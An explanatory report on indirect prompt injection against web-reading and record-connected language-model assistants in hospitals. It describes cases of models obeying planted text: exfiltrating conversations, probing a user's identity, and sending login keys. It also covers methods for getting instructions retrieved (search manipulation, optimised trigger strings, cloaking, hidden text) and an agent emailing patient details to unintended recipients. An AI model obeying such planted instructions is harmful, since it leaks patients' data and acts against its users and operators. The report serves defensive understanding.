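# Prompt injection through web pages and the security risk to health systems

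## Language models that read the web and their use in hospitals

A language model is a program that continues text, trained on very large amounts of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. On its own, a model can draw only on its training and on what the user types. Since 2023 the large AI companies have connected their models to search engines and web pages, and hospitals have begun connecting models to patients' records. A model with both connections reads confidential notes about patients and also pages written by strangers. A stranger can include text in a page that the model treats as an instruction. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Security specialists worry that a model that follows such an instruction could leak patient data or help criminals get into a hospital's network.

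### One request, step by step

Staff at a fictional hospital use an assistant built on a language model. The assistant can search the web, read the electronic health record (the database that holds patients' notes, results, orders and prescriptions) and send messages to colleagues and to addresses outside the hospital. A pharmacist asks it whether a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, can safely start an antifungal drug that came on the market this year.

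*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) describes a hypothetical but representative healthcare assistant made of ordinary parts. It has five components: a web application where people type their questions, a platform that stores the records, outside resources such as clinical databases and translation services, the language model, and an "orchestrator" that plans the work and passes requests between the other four.

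The model receives a system prompt before the pharmacist's question. Whoever runs the product, here the hospital or its supplier, writes this prompt as a set of standing instructions. These might be to answer clinical staff briefly, cite sources and never alter a prescription.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude then searches when a request depends on information that is recent, changing or outside its training, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge. A question about warfarin and aspirin might therefore not trigger a search, while a question about a drug launched this year very probably will. The operator can use the system prompt to make searches more or less likely, and can also cap their number. Looking up a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more.

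To search the web, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the search tool and gives a query. Ordinary software then runs the search and returns the results to the model. If the pharmacist's question needs more than these results, the model can call a second tool, described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which retrieves the full text at a web address and extracts the text from PDF files. With this tool, the model can open only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier results contained. The tool returns a web page as plain text, without most of the layout, colour and type size that people use to judge a page.

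Engineers use the term "retrieval" for fetching outside text, whether from the web or a document library. The software puts the retrieved text into the context window, which is all the text available to the model when it produces an answer. In the pharmacist's case, the window holds the system prompt, the question, the search results and the pages. It also holds the patient's medication list and latest blood results, which the model fetched from the health record with another tool call.

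Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic estimates that an average web page has about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. The pharmacist's question is perhaps 40 tokens long. Three ordinary pages and one paper would give the model more than 130,000 tokens of other people's writing.

In newer versions of the search tool, the model can write and run a small program that picks the relevant passages from the results before they reach the context window. Anthropic lists web search as eligible for use under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but excludes this filtering. A hospital that relies on that eligibility must therefore use the basic mode, in which every search result enters the context window.

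The model then writes an answer with citations or makes another tool call. It can message the patient's doctor the same way it searched, by writing a line of structured text that software carries out. The same model therefore reads web pages written by strangers and writes commands to the hospital's systems.

### Four set-ups

Many assistants include only some of these steps, and the risk depends heavily on which ones. The most important factors are whose writing enters the context window and what happens to the model's output. A model that takes actions through tools, such as opening pages, querying records or sending messages, is an agent. The other three set-ups in the table end by displaying text on a screen.

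| Set-up | What the model reads | What it can do | Example in a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | The system prompt and what the user types or dictates | Write text for the user | Turning a doctor's dictation into a letter |
| Closed document library | The same, plus documents that the hospital holds or has chosen | Write text for the user | Answering from the hospital's own drug guidelines |
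| Web search, answers only | The same as with no retrieval, plus pages that anyone may have written | Write text for the user, and send out search queries and page requests | Answering a drug question without access to the record |
| Agent in logged-in accounts | Web pages, records, mail and whatever else the accounts open | Change things: send messages, fill in forms, edit entries | The fictional assistant |

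These categories are less distinct than they look in a table. The general public can't add text to a closed library, but a hospital's files contain plenty of writing from elsewhere, such as referral letters and notes from other clinics. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, point out that an attacker could hide instructions in imported notes or outside documents, which a model connected to the health record would then process. An assistant that only answers questions can still send details from the conversation outside the hospital in its search queries.

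Some systems fall between answering questions and acting on their own. Goh and colleagues give the example of a discharge assistant that drafts a patient's instructions and prepares changes to the medication list, but cannot update the list until a clinician approves. With this kind of system, or one that only answers questions, a person sees a misled model's output before it takes effect. A pharmacist, for example, may notice that the advice about warfarin looks wrong. If an agent sends its own messages, nobody can check them first.

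The fictional assistant belongs in the last row of the table because it reads the open web and the record and can also send messages outside the hospital. Anthropic warns developers about much the same combination, saying that letting a model fetch web content while it handles untrusted text and sensitive data creates a risk of exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system to a place the attacker can read. It advises developers to use the web fetch tool only in trusted environments or with data that is not sensitive, and suggests restricting the tool to a list of known safe sites or switching it off. A hospital that follows this advice can still have a useful assistant, but it will do less than the pharmacist's.

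### Patient data, breaches and ransomware

Under US law, protected health information is identifiable information that a healthcare provider, an insurer or one of their contractors holds about a person's health, care or payment for care. Examples include a patient's medication list and a bill with a name on it.

A data breach happens when someone obtains, sees or discloses such information without permission, even if no attacker is involved. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an agent from the transcription service Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

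Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that nobody can open them until the organisation pays for the key or restores its backups. The criminals usually steal data first and threaten to publish it, so one attack can be both a data breach and a shutdown. In a hospital, the shutdown also affects patients, because staff lose the records and systems they work from.

### Adoption by late 2026

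American hospitals have taken up language models quickly. The best independent figures come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), a study by researchers at a federal health agency and two universities. They analysed responses from 2,203 hospitals to a national survey that ran from April to October 2025, weighting them to represent all non-federal acute care hospitals in the country. By this estimate, 77% of those hospitals used some form of generative AI, the kind that produces new text.

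The researchers describe this as more than double the rate of a year earlier, which slightly overstates the change. The earlier figure comes from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which used a 2024 survey that asked only about tools built into the health record. The share of hospitals using such tools nearly doubled, from 31.5% to 61%. That is slightly more than hospitals had planned in 2024, when a further 24.7% expected to start within the year.

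Most of this use has little to do with the open web. The most common application, used at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which gives a model little reason to open a web page. About a third of hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries, a third to summarise charts for nursing handovers, and a third to run chatbots for patients. Clinical decision support, the category nearest to the pharmacist's question, was used at 54%, but that figure includes older predictive software as well as language models. The questionnaire did not cover agents or web access. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% had some tools from outside developers other than the supplier of their health record, and those developers may partly decide what the tools can read and do.

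The figures for agents are weaker and vary more. The highest comes from the survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials that Bettelheim reported for Axios in October 2026. Of those officials, 28% said their organisations had agents in production and another 44% said they were piloting or testing them. According to TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026), the security company Imprivata commissioned the survey from the research firm Vanson Bourne. Imprivata sells tools for managing who and what can access a hospital's systems, so it benefits if hospitals believe agents are spreading and poorly controlled. The respondents also seem to have used the word "agent" loosely. They estimated that agents take part in about a third of clinical operational workflows, which is hard to reconcile with 28% of organisations having any in production.

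Other counts from 2025 and early 2026 are lower:

- Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness* presents research with The Health Management Academy, published in January 2026, in which 3% of senior executives at US provider organisations had agents in live workflows and 43% were piloting or testing them. A third had no plans to explore agents within one to two years. Microsoft sells AI agents, so a figure this low at least does not flatter its business.
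- The consultancy McKinsey found in the last quarter of 2025 that 19% of US healthcare leaders worked in organisations that had implemented agents, with another 51% at the proof-of-concept stage. Its sample includes insurers and health technology firms, and the technology firms were the furthest ahead.
- The research firm KLAS interviewed healthcare organisations through 2025, and in KLAS's *Healthcare AI Update 2025* explicit mentions of agents make up only a small fraction of thousands of reported uses. Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025* gives the numbers: of more than 3,000 respondents, 17 brought up agents and a single organisation reported using them.

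The figures differ partly because KLAS counted people who raised the subject of agents, while AI and security officials in the Imprivata survey were asked about them directly. Growth in use probably explains some of the difference too, since the Imprivata survey is the most recent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* cites Census Bureau data showing that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI of any kind in early autumn 2026, up from 18.1% in November 2025, though that sector includes far more than hospitals. A reasonable guess is that by late 2026 well over 3% of US health systems, but still a minority, ran agents in daily work, and that many more were testing them. None of these figures separates agents that can read the open web from those that cannot, so they don't show how many hospitals have an assistant like the pharmacist's.

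Meanwhile, suppliers are making assistants connected to patient records available to many clinicians. Pennic (2026), in *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems*, reports that the company Abridge has extended such an assistant across more than 300 health systems. The number of clinicians who use it may be much smaller than the number who have access to it.

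Hospitals may also have AI tools that their IT departments do not know about. In the Imprivata survey, 72% of leaders said that staff "at least sometimes" deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval (Gliadkovskaya, 2026, *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*). A hospital where this happened once or twice could count towards the 72%. A survey by the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer (2026), which like Imprivata has products to sell, also found unauthorised use, but with smaller numbers. In that survey, 40% of respondents had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one.

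TechTarget reports that 37% of respondents to the Imprivata survey described their organisation's way of giving agents identities and limiting their permissions as ad hoc or unapproved. Those limits affect what a misled agent could reach.

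## What indirect prompt injection is and what it is not

Suppose that the pharmacist's assistant opens a page about the new antifungal drug, and the page contains a sentence addressed to AI systems with an order to email the patient's medication list to a stranger. If the assistant sends the email, it has fallen for an indirect prompt injection. An event counts as one when four conditions hold:

- Someone other than the user and the operator wrote the text.
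- The system took in the text as material for a task, such as a page to search or a letter to summarise.
- The model treated the text as an instruction.
- The result departed from what the user and the operator wanted.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) defines the attack in similar terms and adds that the text enters the model's input "during normal operation". The attacker doesn't have to break into anything. The pharmacist asks a routine question, the search tool works as designed, and the author of the page may not know that the hospital exists.

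An instruction planted on a web page becomes a successful attack only if a model reads it and acts on it. Many planted instructions are on pages that no assistant opens, and models read many others without acting on them.

A test from May 2026 met all four conditions in a real product. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes how researchers at Brave, a browser company, asked Tabstack, a Mozilla service that browses the web for AI agents, to summarise a page. They controlled the page and had added instructions that a human visitor could not see. Tabstack's agent followed those instructions instead of writing the summary. It went to a form on another site, filled in the conversation so far and submitted it to Brave's server without asking for confirmation. Brave and Mozilla make competing browsers, so Brave had some interest in finding the flaw,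 but Mozilla confirmed it within a day and had fixed it by the start of June.

### Why a model follows a stranger's text

Most software handles instructions and data separately, so a word processor can save a letter containing the words "delete all files" without deleting anything. A language model receives both in its context window as a single sequence of tokens and predicts which token comes next. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

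Developers insert special markers, called role tags, into the model's input to show where the system prompt, the user's message or the output of a tool begins. They then train the model to prioritise the system prompt over the user and the user over any tool. A web page arrives under the tool tag, so the model should treat its text as information, not instructions. However, no mechanism in the model prevents it from obeying that text. The model learned the ranking from examples and can fail to apply it to text that differs from them.

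Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well models keep track of who is speaking. They placed each of several passages of ordinary web text under five different tags: system, user, tool, the model's answer and the model's own reasoning. The wording stayed the same, so any consistent difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the tag. They trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to recognise that difference. The probe could then estimate which role the model assigned to any other text.

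They next gave four models 200 real conversations in which they had relabelled the users' messages as tool output. The probe gave an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that these messages came from the user, and never more than 20% that they came from a tool. If the models had relied on the tags, the probe would have classified the messages as tool output, so the source the models assigned to a message depended mainly on how the text sounded.

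This misjudgement also predicted how often an agent obeyed. In 1,000 trials, the agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. The command was always the same, but the researchers varied the words around it. Some versions claimed that the user had written the command, a claim that anyone who can edit a web page can add. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as the user's and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The versions that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% on the probe's scale.

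Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with text that imitates a model's private reasoning. They attached forged reasoning to harmful requests, and models complied about as often when the argument was absurd (60%) as when it was plausible (63%). When another model reworded the forgeries, keeping the argument but not the style of a model's reasoning, compliance fell from 61% to 10%.

One limit of this evidence is that a role probe needs access to a model's internals, so the researchers could use it only on four openly available models, which are smaller than the leading commercial ones. Another is that most of the models they attacked resisted ordinary planted commands, obeying 0% to 2% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to the models having memorised familiar attacks. Their argument is good, because adding forged reasoning to the same commands raised the rate to between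 56% and 70%, and a model that reliably recognised tool output as tool output should have ignored both versions.

Researchers have also tried to build the missing separation into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) changes embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. In a standard model, a word has the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data, which marks them from the model's first layer onward as tokens it should not execute. Models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without extra safety training. Someone writing a web page can imitate a style of writing but not this rotation.

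Models that run on a user's own computer have the same weakness. Brave also tested Cotypist, a program that suggests the next words as a person types and runs entirely on the user's Mac. Instructions in a local document led it to suggest inaccurate text and to display the user's login details as suggestions. This matters for hospitals because, as Goh and colleagues point out, privacy rules often push them towards running their own models. Such a model keeps records away from an outside AI company, but it can still follow instructions in the documents it reads.

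### The confused deputy

Security engineers described a similar problem decades before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file where the compiler would save debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there.

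The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging notes. The customer did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records, which were lost.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program that acts for others and can be tricked into misusing its authority. The compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, but it had no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file.

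The fictional hospital assistant is in a similar position. A stranger cannot open the health record, but the assistant can, because the hospital gave it access so it could help staff. By planting an instruction, the stranger can use that access. The possible harm therefore depends on what the assistant is allowed to do.

Hardy's solution was to combine the name of a file with the permission to use it, in an object called a capability. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them. This works because a compiler's fixed code can specify which permission to use at each step. A language model chooses its next step from everything in its context window, including the stranger's sentence. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language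 models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. David C also writes that developers should plan for some remaining risk because a complete cure may never exist.

### From a translation trick to a named attack

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted a series of examples with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Goodside asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the translation request and output a mocking phrase. GPT-3 produced the phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

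The next day Simon Willison, a software developer, named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. He pointed out that companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed. Three days later a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Twitter users quickly got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten the president. Willison wrote in a follow-up post, *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), that he knew how to defeat many other kinds of attack but had no reliable way to defeat this one.

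In these examples, the attacker wrote to the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone leaves text where somebody else's model will retrieve it. Few products that retrieved text in this way existed when the researchers began, so they built a mock assistant that ran on GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model. It could search, open web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. Its tools returned material the researchers had prepared and had no access to real systems.

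The researchers demonstrated several kinds of attack on this assistant. An incoming email made it forward the same planted text to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might read it. In another test, it saved part of a planted instruction in its notes and followed it again in a later session, after a reset. It also fetched new instructions from a server that stood in for the attacker's.

Greshake and colleagues then tested two real products, including Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in Edge. They put the instructions in files on their own computers to avoid exposing the public to them. In one test, the instruction was to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, with no advice on how. After a question about the weather, Bing Chat asked about the user's plans and work. When the user said they were a journalist, it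 asked whether they wrote under their real name. Other planted instructions made it promote a fake gift card or summarise search results wrongly. At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed the same kind of prompt when it came from a page.

The other product was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Planted comments could influence its suggestions, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much weaker in large projects.

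The researchers demonstrated these attacks but did not measure how often they worked. They noted that the instructions were easy to write and that a first draft was often enough. They reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft and published their prompts so that others could study defences. NIST now treats indirect prompt injection as a separate class in its taxonomy of attacks on AI.

### Attacks that are easily mistaken for it

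NIST sorts attacks partly by what the attacker can control. To carry out an indirect prompt injection, an attacker must control something the model will read, such as a web page or a document, but does not need access to the model.

In a **direct prompt injection**, the attacker is the person using the system. Goh and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a hospital's model to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV. The hospital can identify that user and restrict the account. In an indirect injection, the account might belong to an innocent pharmacist. The distinction is less clear when users paste in text from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues mention websites that add a hidden prompt to text copied by a visitor, who then unknowingly pastes it into a chatbot. This is still an indirect attack because someone other than the user wrote the instruction.

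**Jailbreaking** means getting a model to break its own safety rules, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous medical advice as fiction. Specialists disagree about how it relates to prompt injection. NIST classes it as a kind of direct attack, while Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two. In his definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires joining a developer's trusted text with somebody else's untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking is an attempt to get round a model's built-in safety filters.

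Willison's distinction is more useful for a hospital. Emailing a medication list is a normal task for the fictional assistant, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests might still do it. An attacker can also combine the methods, as Greshake and colleagues did when they used jailbreaking language on a page to make Bing Chat give false summaries.

**Data poisoning** happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds harmful material to the training data, and the effects carry into every conversation with the model. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical misinformation in just 0.001% of the training tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text. A planted instruction doesn't change the model, and it normally has no effect once it is out of the context window. If an assistant saves the instruction in its notes, as the mock assistant did, the effect can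 last longer, but deleting the notes removes it.

An **adversarial perturbation** is a small change to an input that causes a model to make a mistake. Goh and colleagues give the example of a question about a lethal dose of aspirin, with a few letters replaced by similar-looking Cyrillic ones so that a safety filter may miss it. The altered letters don't add an instruction for the model, as a prompt injection would. Images can carry either kind of attack. Slight changes to the pixels of a skin photograph would be a perturbation, while written instructions in the photograph would be a prompt injection if the model obeyed them.

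*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviewed 116 papers, criticises earlier surveys for grouping attacks that need different defences. For example, those surveys use the label "adversarial inputs" for both mathematical changes to a model's input and documents that corrupt an agent's memory. Developers would have to deal with the first in the model and the second in the software that manages the memory.

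**Misinformation** is the hardest to distinguish from prompt injection because both can reach the model through the same page and lead to the same wrong answer. Greshake and colleagues warned that people could flood the web with false claims until these dominated chatbots' summaries, without giving the chatbots any instructions. A filter that removed every planted instruction would not remove those claims.

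### Four borderline cases

In each case below, an outsider wrote the text and the assistant read it as part of a task, so the table covers only the other two conditions.

| Text on the page | Does the model treat it as an instruction? | Is the result unwanted? | Indirect prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim about a drug, with no instruction | No | Yes | No, it is misinformation |
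| A request that AI systems add context to their summaries | Yes, if the model complies | Usually not | Usually not |
| A notice meant to stop AI systems from copying the site | Yes, if the model complies | Depends on the notice and the operator's policy | Sometimes |
| A security article that opens with an order to AI agents | Yes, if the model complies | Yes, if the order interferes with the task | Yes, if both conditions hold |

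Suppose the false drug page claims that the antifungal is safe with warfarin, and the assistant repeats this to the pharmacist. The assistant has used the page as information, as intended, but has misjudged its reliability. This would become indirect prompt injection if the page also told AI systems to distrust all other sources and the assistant complied. Khodayari and colleagues found hundreds of pages with an instruction of that kind.

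Instructions to AI systems embedded in web pages can be harmless. Google's threat intelligence teams searched archived web pages from late 2025 and early 2026 and found site owners asking AI systems to include relevant background in summaries, which Google classed as benign. A drug information site might, for example, ask AI assistants to remind pharmacists to check the patient's kidney function, and the pharmacist would probably welcome the reminder. But an assistant that adds the reminder because of an instruction on the page might also follow an instruction to add false information or send the reader to another site. Google points out that such instructions would make the same technique malicious.

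Notices against copying vary more. Some tell AI systems not to collect the page. A hospital may want its assistant to respect such a notice, and the pharmacist would then lose one source, but nobody's wishes would be overridden. Other notices are meant to sabotage the AI system, such as one Google found that directs AI agents to a page of endless text, apparently to waste their resources. If the pharmacist's assistant followed it and failed to answer, all four conditions would hold, even if the site's owner only wanted to protect the site. Khodayari and colleagues count protective notices as "defensive" prompt injections, so their totals include much more than attempts to harm users.

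With security articles, it matters whether the author is giving an AI an order or quoting one. Google found that most of the matches from a simple search were educational material about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues excluded such matches by checking whether the text works as an instruction to a model or only describes, quotes or explains one. An order to AI agents at the top of an article therefore counts as an instruction, whatever the rest of the article is about, but a quoted example further down does not.

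However, a model may follow instructions that a page only quotes. Brave's report on Tabstack quotes the instructions that its researchers used, and an assistant summarising the report could conceivably obey them. Khodayari and colleagues would not count the quotation as an injection, because nobody addressed it to a model, but under the four conditions it would be an indirect prompt injection without an attacker. Their test is suitable for counting web pages, but a hospital investigating a leaked medication list would need the four conditions, because the patient's data would be just as exposed if the assistant had obeyed a quotation.

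## How planted text reaches a model

Four things must happen before a stranger's instruction can make the pharmacist's assistant email them a medication list. The instruction must appear on a web page, the assistant must retrieve that page, the instruction must remain after the page is converted to text, and the model must follow it. Preventing any one of these stops the attack, but some are much easier to prevent than others.

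### Getting text onto a page

The simplest method is to publish a website, which needs nobody's approval. But new sites rank low in search results, so an attacker may prefer a page that already has readers. They could post a comment or review, submit a product listing, buy an advertisement or break into somebody else's site. Moderators, marketplaces, advertising reviewers and the site's own security can each block one of these routes.

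Pages the public can edit make up a sizeable part of what AI systems read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied three open-source research agents, which run many searches and write a report from the results. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses these agents retrieved were on platforms such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The researchers did not test how long a planted comment would survive moderation. After an early draft of their work received publicity, moderators of an online medical supplements community recognised that they were already dealing with such attacks and tightened their rules.

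A hospital can block most of these routes by restricting its assistant to a list of known sites, as Anthropic suggests. The restriction fails if a listed site has a comment section or if an attacker breaks into the site. Zhang and colleagues tried a less strict version, removing eight platforms that host user content from one agent's results. The average quality score of the agent's reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although they warn that the score is not very sensitive to the choice of sources. A hospital would probably lose even less quality on questions about drug interactions.

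### Getting the page retrieved

Search engines rank pages by how well they match a query and by signs of quality, such as links from other sites. Website owners have long manipulated these rankings to attract human visitors, and an attacker can use the same methods to get a model to read a page.

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, built four classes of planted page:

- pages that repeat likely search terms in the title and opening sentence
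- "doorway" pages that open with a summary tailored to the query
- near copies of a relevant document
- pages with search terms in fields that the search engine indexes but readers rarely see

Each page also carried an instruction. The researchers added the pages to a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts and ran 300 queries. An ordinary keyword ranking placed the planted page among the top ten results in 94% of cases. A commercial search engine would be much harder to manipulate because it has billions of competing pages and also uses links, freshness and the publisher's reputation, which the experiment left out.

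Zhou and colleagues then added a filter that scored each result for signs of ranking manipulation and text resembling an instruction, and kept suspicious pages out of the context window. This cut the figure from 94% to 16%, and the filter wrongly withheld only about 0.6% of clean results. However, the researchers trained it on the same four classes of page, and nobody revised the pages to get past it. The filter was also less reliable on instructions phrased as ordinary questions. With one ranking method, half of the pages in one such group got through.

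A newer trade, generative engine optimisation, aims to get sources into AI-written answers. *SCI-Defense* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adding citations, quotations or statistics to a source can raise its visibility in these answers by up to about 40%. According to *GEO-Bench* (2026), attacks that researchers designed for product rankings have also worked on conversational search engines in public use. Other methods have been tested less realistically; the one in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), for example, has only been tried on a simplified ranking system.

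An attacker can avoid the ranking problem by adding text to a page that already ranks well. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software and how to cancel a broadband contract. For each topic, they found the user-written page that an agent retrieved most often and added about 13 words recommending a product or service that did not exist. They added the words by intercepting the search results, so nothing false went onto the live web.

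The altered text reached the agents in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When it did, the final report mentioned the fictional product 38% to 51% of the time, for an overall success rate of 22% to 37% of all runs. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so newer systems may respond differently. The added words contained no instruction, so this was misinformation rather than prompt injection, but an instruction could reach a model the same way.

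The results for health questions depended on who writes about the subject. On two of the 11 topics, supplements for building muscle and for losing weight, the planted text almost never reached the agents because few user-written pages kept recurring in the search results. The researchers later ran 460 questions adapted from online communities, mostly about substances with little evidence behind them. The planted text reached the agent in 21.5% of those runs, and the agent recommended a made-up compound in 10%. A question about warfarin is probably closer to the two supplement topics, since official drug information is plentiful.

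### Poisoning a document library

Outsiders can get text into a closed library even though it has no public search engine in front of it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes two ways. An attacker can publish a web page that the library later indexes, or submit a document through a legitimate channel, such as a product review or a support ticket. Referral letters enter a hospital's files in the second way.

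Many libraries find documents by meaning rather than keyword. An embedding model converts the question and each document into a list of numbers, and the software retrieves the few documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's. To be retrieved, a planted document therefore has to be more similar to the question than nearly all the genuine ones.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack on such a library. The software must retrieve the planted document, and the document must lead the model to the attacker's answer. These can conflict, because a document that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but gives no answer. The researchers therefore wrote each document in two parts, one for each condition. They added five documents per question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts, without access to the retrieval software or the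 language model. For 97% of the questions, the model gave the answer they had chosen.

Those documents contained false information rather than instructions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number of planted texts to one per question. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues did the same with instructions. They used 11 public collections, two of them biomedical, and the largest had 8.8 million documents. They planted one document for each of 100 questions per collection and checked whether it was among the five that the software retrieved.

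A document containing only the instruction was never retrieved from any of the collections. The researchers then put a short string of tokens, which they call a trigger, in front of it. To find a trigger, their program generated thousands of random candidates and measured how similar each one made the document to the question. It kept the best fifth, generated new candidates resembling those, and repeated the process 30 times. This cost as little as $0.21 per question.

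With triggers of five to ten tokens, the planted document was almost always among the top five results in seven of the collections, including one of the biomedical ones. In two harder collections, the trigger had to be about 15 tokens long for the document to reach the top five more than roughly 80% of the time. Success depended on how many genuine documents closely matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. A hospital library with many documents on warfarin should therefore be harder to poison on that subject than one with a single leaflet.

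Each trigger is built for a particular question, so the attacker has to guess what users will ask. The attack is also more likely to work if the attacker knows which embedding model the library uses. In a test on financial documents, triggers built with a small open model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's embedding model. Triggers built with OpenAI's model worked better on other models, averaging 74% across the models tested. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret would give a hospital only a little protection.

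Chang and colleagues also ran the attack from start to finish. They planted one email in a mailbox, then asked a multi-agent system running on OpenAI's GPT-4o an ordinary question about a subject that many genuine emails covered. In up to 80% of trials, the system retrieved the planted email and sent out secret login keys.

A hospital can control who adds documents to its library and have a reviewer check them. The reviewer might notice an instruction to an AI system or a string of meaningless tokens, but could easily miss a false statement in ordinary medical language. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes an altered chest X-ray report. The original found nothing acute, while the altered version describes a mildly enlarged heart and slight shadowing in the lungs, and nothing about its style looks suspicious.

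### Pages that change for AI visitors

After the pharmacist's assistant chooses a search result, its software requests the page from the site's server. The server can send different content to different visitors, which is called cloaking. An attacker could show the planted instruction only to AI agents, so hospital security staff who opened the same address would see a harmless page.

AI agents are fairly easy to recognise. Many give a name such as "ChatGPT-User" with each request. *A Whole New World* (2025), which proposes this kind of attack, lists other signs, including traces of browser automation software and forms completed instantly. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) used the timing of web traffic, details of the network connection and behaviour in the browser to tell different agents apart.

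Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often popular sites treat AI agents differently. They requested the same pages under a browser's name and under the names of AI agents, keeping everything else the same. They also repeated the browser's request to see how much each page changed on its own. Requests under the name ChatGPT-User received the same page from 74% of sites, a refusal from 21% and an altered page from 5%.

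Most of the alterations had little to do with AI, since a bot with an unknown name received altered pages from 2.9% of sites. Only four of the 4,705 sites sent text addressed to AI agents that a browser did not receive. Three were documentation sites with notes for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI agents a page containing a bank's sponsored text. Neither human visitors nor requests under the name of Google's search crawler received it.

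These numbers could exclude a careful attacker, because Chen and colleagues did not send their requests from the AI companies' own network addresses. A site that checked the address before switching pages would have looked normal. Some sites evidently do check, since Anthropic's real fetching tool received 77% of the 180 pages that had refused the researchers' imitation of it. The researchers recommend that AI search services also fetch each page as an ordinary browser would and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy.

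### From web page to plain text

A web page contains text and styling rules that set the text's colour, size and position and whether it appears at all. A browser applies these rules before showing the page to a person. The software that prepares a page for a model often ignores them and collects only the text. White text on a white background is invisible in the browser, but in the collected text it looks like any other sentence. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that website owners used this trick on search engines 25 years ago.

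Many conversion tools also drop comments and image descriptions because both are stored separately from the main text. Programmers leave comments in a page's code, and browsers never display them. Image descriptions are written for people who cannot see the images.

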